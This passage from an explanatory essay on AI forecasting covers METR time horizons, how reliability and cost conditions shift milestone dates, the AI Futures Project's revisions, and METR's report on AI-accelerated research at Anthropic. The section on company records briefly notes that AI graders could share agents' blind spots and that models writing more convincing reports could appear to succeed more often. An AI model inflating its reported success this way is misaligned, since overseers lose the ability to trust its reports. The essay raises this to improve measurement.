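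Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to argue against a critic who had extrapolated very short timelines from METR's horizons and ECI. The disagreement is partly about which measure matters. An agent with a 16-minute horizon at 80% success could still speed up research a great deal if researchers start many attempts and quickly discard the failures. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Naam's figures are a strong argument against unsupervised automation in the near term, but a weaker one against faster research by people and agents working together.

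### What company records can and cannot show

Company records can show how often people step in and what they would give up to keep their agents, which no benchmark measures. In OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would trade 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best coding agents. In a separate question, the median respondent would trade 30% of the team's computing power. The headcount question is close to an exchange test. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, agents make each person's work about 1.7 times as valuable.

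The Automated Coder milestone is much further away by this measure. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 20 for that milestone, which by the same arithmetic would justify giving up 95% of the staff. The comparison is loose because his figure covers only coding, while the survey covers all of a team's work. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae. The choices in both surveys were hypothetical.

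The weakness of these records is that the company being measured decides what counts as success and can change its method between reports, as Naam notes OpenAI did in November. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also use AI to judge the agents' work. A classifier with the same blind spots as the agents would miss the same mistakes, and a newer model that writes more convincing reports could seem to succeed more often. People could test for this by grading a random sample of the sessions.

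Outside evaluators can help only as much as a company allows. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Cotra, who works at METR, asked for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Naam used almost no Anthropic data for the same reason. OpenAI supports mandatory public reporting of such measures.

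Even accurate success rates would not show how much faster research is going. TechRadar notes that OpenAI's activity figures don't establish faster scientific progress. Researchers may, for example, use the saved time to run experiments that lead nowhere. Google reports that AI has automated some components, but that the whole process has not become significantly faster.

The success rates also need a human baseline. If researchers finish 90% of two-to-four-hour tasks without asking anyone for help, agents at 46% are far behind. If colleagues usually have to answer a question or fix a tool before the work can continue, the researchers' rate under OpenAI's rule might be 60%. A company could measure the human rate by giving a random sample of delegated tasks to staff as well as agents, timing the staff, and having people grade both sets of results without knowing which is which. This would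 also settle whose working time the task lengths describe.

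## How the conditions move forecast dates

To put a date on a milestone, a forecaster needs to know how often AI succeeds today and how fast it is improving. The forecaster can then convert the gap between current ability and the milestone into months, which is simple if time horizons grow at a steady rate.

### The delay from a stricter condition

Suppose the time horizon doubles every *d* months, and the strict version of a milestone needs a horizon *G* times as long as the loose version. The horizon then has to double log₂ *G* more times, so the strict version arrives later by

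delay = *d* · log₂ *G*

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so the ratio between them, *G*, is about 11 and log₂ *G* is 3.4. With a doubling time of four months, the 80% horizon would need about 14 months to reach 289 minutes. Someone who expects AI to succeed on half of all week-long tasks in January 2028 should therefore expect it to succeed on 80% of them around March 2029. Cutting the required task length from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which moves the forecast date about 6 months earlier.

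The table applies the rule to gaps from earlier sections, using a doubling time of four months and METR's original estimate of about seven.

| Change in the condition | *G* | Delay, 4-month doubling | Delay, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years of work instead of one | 3 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 80% success instead of 50%, METR's average | 5 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 80% instead of 50%, Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 14 months | 24 months |
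| 99% instead of 50%, constant-failure model | 70 | 25 months | 43 months |
| 99% instead of 50%, logistic curve with METR's average slope | 200 | 31 months | 54 months |
| 99% instead of 50%, logistic curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons | 2,500 | 45 months | 79 months |

The highest and lowest estimates for 99% reliability differ by a factor of about 36, but because the delay depends on the logarithm of the estimate, the forecast dates are less than two years apart at a four-month doubling time. An error in the doubling time changes every delay in the same proportion.

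The kind of work can matter as much as the success rate. Redwood Research now estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite, and considers a factor well above 100 plausible. It had previously expected a factor of about 4. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 20 corresponds to 17 months of progress and a factor of 100 to 27 months. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, which widens the gap by another four to six months. A forecaster who leaves out "easy to check" could therefore be off by about two years, even with the right success rate.

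### When the rule breaks

The rule holds only if the loose and strict horizons grow equally fast. If they don't, the delay depends on how long the tasks are. Between February and November 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.9 months and the 80% horizon every 10.6 months. If both rates had continued from Opus 4.5, AI would have reached a 50% success rate on 160-hour tasks (about a month of work) in 20 months and an 80% success rate in 90 months, almost six years later.

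That did not happen. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Although METR measured the two models on different suites, the 80% horizon clearly grew much faster than either the steady rule or the 2025 rates implied. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes may have been too low. A reader commenting on the online post *METR Time Horizons* also relayed the suggestion that noise had inflated the recent 50% horizons. Either error can create a temporary gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, so one model's two horizons are a weak basis for predicting a delay. However, Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest that the gap may last longer in real work.

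The doubling time may also change. The same post estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, but predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer scale it up as quickly. If doubling times returned to seven months, the 14-month delay for Opus 4.5 would become 24 months.

Others expect horizons to grow at an accelerating rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the usual argument that an AI which has learned to plan and correct errors over several weeks should also manage several months. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A gap of 3.4 doublings then takes 12 months to cross if it starts now, but only about 4 months if it starts after ten more doublings. All future doublings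 together take 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length by then. On such a trend, whether a milestone requires one year of work or three matters much less to the forecast than whether the trend is real. A requirement 12.5 doublings away takes 50 months at a steady four months per doubling and 29 months on the accelerating trend.

The rule gives no answer if the AI can't reach the required reliability at any task length. For example, an AI that fails on 2% of tasks of every length has no 99% horizon. The date then depends on when developers fix what causes those failures, and a trend in task length doesn't predict when that will happen.

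### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts in public and often explains why, so its record shows how definitions and evidence together affect forecast dates. The table gives the median dates of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. A forecaster's median date is the one they think the milestone is equally likely to come before or after.

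| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "Intelligence explosion" (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
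| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing *AI 2027*, but the group kept 2027 in the title because he still thought it the most likely single year. Lifland's model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he added time for mistakes he might not have noticed in the model.

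The superhuman coder's cost and speed conditions seem likely to have a large effect on forecast dates, since they require roughly 900 times as much output as the Automated Coder milestone does. If the computing needed for coding work fell five- to tenfold a year, as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has, closing that gap would take about three to four years, or less if the company also bought more computers.

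However, the AI Futures Project describes the superhuman coder as only "somewhat stronger" than the Automated Coder. Both views can be right if the first AI able to replace the engineers is already much faster and cheaper than they are, because it would then be most of the way to the stricter milestone. Forecasters who disagree about the effect of a cost or speed condition may really disagree about how much faster and cheaper than the engineers that first AI will be.

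When the group adopted the looser milestone, Lifland's median moved later, from 2030 to early 2032. A looser definition alone would have moved it earlier, so the delay must have come from changes in his evidence or model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with the scenario's prediction of 85%. The grade for time horizons depended on the comparison. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the group's published chart, which contained an error.

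### April 2026: a shorter requirement and a faster trend

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier and gave four main reasons. They had switched to METR's second task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. They also shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Finally, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

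The steady rule gives a rough estimate of the effect of the last two changes. The table starts from an 80% horizon of one hour, about that of Opus 4.6, and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Required 80% horizon | 5.5-month doubling time | 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 69 months | 50 months |
| One year | 60 months | 44 months |

Together, the two changes bring the milestone forward by 25 months. The shorter requirement accounts for 6 to 9 of those months, depending on which change is applied first, and the faster trend accounts for the rest. Kokotajlo's actual dates are earlier than these and moved by less, because his model allows progress to speed up. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount without the shorter requirement, which also suggests that the trend mattered more.

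The part of the change that came from the requirement also reflected new evidence. The milestone's definition stayed the same, and Kokotajlo changed only the number he translated it into, in response to Opus 4.6.

### August 2026: from task length to uplift

Because no particular horizon clearly corresponds to an Automated Coder, the group added two other measures in August, uplift and revenue. Its simple uplift model assumes that the quantity (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to people's speed, so subtracting 1 leaves only the gain. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at the milestone and *d* is the doubling time of the gain, the wait is

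*d* · log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

In Lifland and colleagues' August post, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The next table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
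|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 required instead of 20 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Uplift today 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift today 4 instead of 2 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 months | November 2027 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, delays the milestone by less than four months. Uncertainty about today's uplift has a much larger effect. The highest figure from METR's developer study was 1.2, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April survey, and the choice between these figures moves the date by about 20 months. Uplift therefore makes the milestone easier to define, but it is hard to measure.

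The doubling time also rests partly on surveys. The staff estimate rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the later one was a geometric mean. The group argues that overconfident answers don't distort the growth rate unless the overconfidence is growing. That is true for a constant bias, but a change in who answers or in how the company averages the answers can look like growth. METR (2026) had already found that the staff survey in a different Anthropic report gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

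In the revenue method, the group fits AI companies' revenue to their models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point increase. The group then guesses how much a company would earn when it has an Automated Coder. Customers pay more for AI that works reliably and cheaply, so revenue reflects these conditions indirectly. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sells instead of using itself.

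Uplift received the most weight. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This is only modest support, since he chose the inputs for all three, and the group concedes that the authors may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Because the dates are similar, though, the new measures explain little of the move in his median from mid-2028 to November 2027.

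Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's 10% and 90% dates were June 2027 and October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029 and gave a 90% chance by January 2050.

The August update also made the forecast dates assume that AI would progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this before and that some authors had already been making that assumption while its documents implied otherwise. Anyone who uses the August dates to predict what will happen has to add time for regulation or voluntary pauses.

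### METR's report on Anthropic

The November forecast drew on a different kind of evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR's researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's staff surveys, data on computing power, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any speedup came from AI.

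thezvi quotes the main findings. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. Its tentative estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

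METR's speedup estimate depends heavily on the analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. The choice of Anthropic models also matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.7 when it released its model Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

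If progress becomes *r* times as fast, the time to a milestone is divided by *r*. A milestone 24 months away at the old pace would arrive in 22 months at 1.1 times that pace, 17 months at 1.4, 13 months at 1.9 and 8 months at 2.9. The choice of analysis can therefore move the date by more than a year, about as much as the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons does.

METR also said its figure could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in AI's usefulness, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further if AI takes over more research tasks. Acceleration can also have causes other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which came from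 a new way of training.

Staff impressions were much more dramatic than the benchmark results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because the answers came from informal polls and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Employees also told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and did little of it on its own.

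Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from verifying much of this. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish also defended the redactions on safety grounds, arguing that helping other companies move faster would increase the risks that worry METR. Critics quoted by Mother Jones questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

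The report also bears on the threshold Anthropic set itself for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently.

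Whether a company reaches this milestone depends partly on the baseline for speed. A measured speedup of 1.9 falls just short of 2, but the words "or expect" let a company count progress it foresees. If the period before October 2025 was unusually slow, the fastest sustained rate would be higher than METR's baseline, so the speedup would be smaller.

### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is consistent with AI accounting for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

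They regard a 1.7-fold increase in overall progress as a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because faster employees don't make experiments run faster.

The group then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
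| Staff-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's measures of research automation continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the feedback from AI speeding up the development of better AI. Its dates are sensitive to the recent past. They became later when the group kept only runs that also had a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because those runs imply slower growth. All the authors now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

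Most of this shift came from evidence. The authors name METR's report as the biggest single influence, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Superhuman AI Researcher both moved earlier by a year or more in three months. Comparing headlines understates the change, because the August post led with dates for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone. Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, and his new date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is at least two years earlier than that.

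METR measured the pace of improvement on well-specified benchmarks, which doesn't directly show how close an AI is to meeting the definition. Whether a company would choose an AI over the best human researchers also depends on the AI's judgement, its costly mistakes and the price of computing. The forecast therefore assumes that when growth on benchmarks speeds up, the other abilities the definition requires also arrive sooner, at a similar rate.

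thezvi agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and suggested that people who made large revisions should have made many of them months earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raised two objections. One is that extra computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, probably drove part of the acceleration. If so, progress may slow when that supply stops growing so fast.

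Tadepalli also objects that the step from superhuman AI research to TED-AI may depend on data from fields outside AI, which faster AI research doesn't produce. METR's report has no evidence about this step. If Tadepalli is right, the Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive early and TED-AI much later, and faster benchmark progress alone would not shorten the delay between them.

### Survey medians

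The wording of survey questions shifts researchers' forecasts by much more than any of the delays above, but this effect doesn't come from reliability, cost or speed conditions. The AI Impacts surveys ask about both HLMI, which concerns tasks, and the full automation of labor, which concerns occupations.

| Survey | Median date for HLMI | Median date for full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2061 | About 2136 |
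| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. They answered before any AI in METR's data had a 50% horizon of an hour, so their answers don't reflect how recent models have changed researchers' views. A journal published the survey only later, and PYMNTS then covered its results as new.

In 2023, the median forecast for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the median for every task, although the two definitions share one cost condition and neither sets a success rate or a working speed. If anything, the date for occupations should be the earlier one, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation.

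The difference must therefore come from how people answer the two questions. Someone asked about tasks may think of writing or programming, while someone asked about occupations may picture a surgeon or a judge and doubt that a machine could do the whole job. Survey medians are a poor basis for detecting a delay of a year or two, because a small change in wording moved the median by decades while all three conditions stayed the same.

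Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, although both surveys used the same cost condition.

To measure the effect of one condition, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same question with only that condition changed. One group might forecast when AI will do a job "better" than people, and another when AI will do it "better and more cheaply". Comparing two existing questions can't isolate the effect of one condition, because the questions usually differ in several ways at once.

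Karger and colleagues varied the level of ability across their three scenarios for 2030, but required human-level cost and reliability in all of them. The economists they surveyed gave an average probability of 61.4% to the moderate or rapid scenario, but the survey did not measure how much higher the probability would be without those two conditions.

The scenarios show how a description can combine several conditions. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all of those that take five days. If these shares of jobs are treated as success rates and "almost all" as 95%, then with METR's average slope the moderate scenario would need a 50% horizon of about 1,200 hours, roughly 150 times the eight hours that the slow one needs. At a four-month doubling time, the two scenarios would be about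 29 months apart. The longer jobs account for about 9 of those months, and the higher success rate for the other 20.
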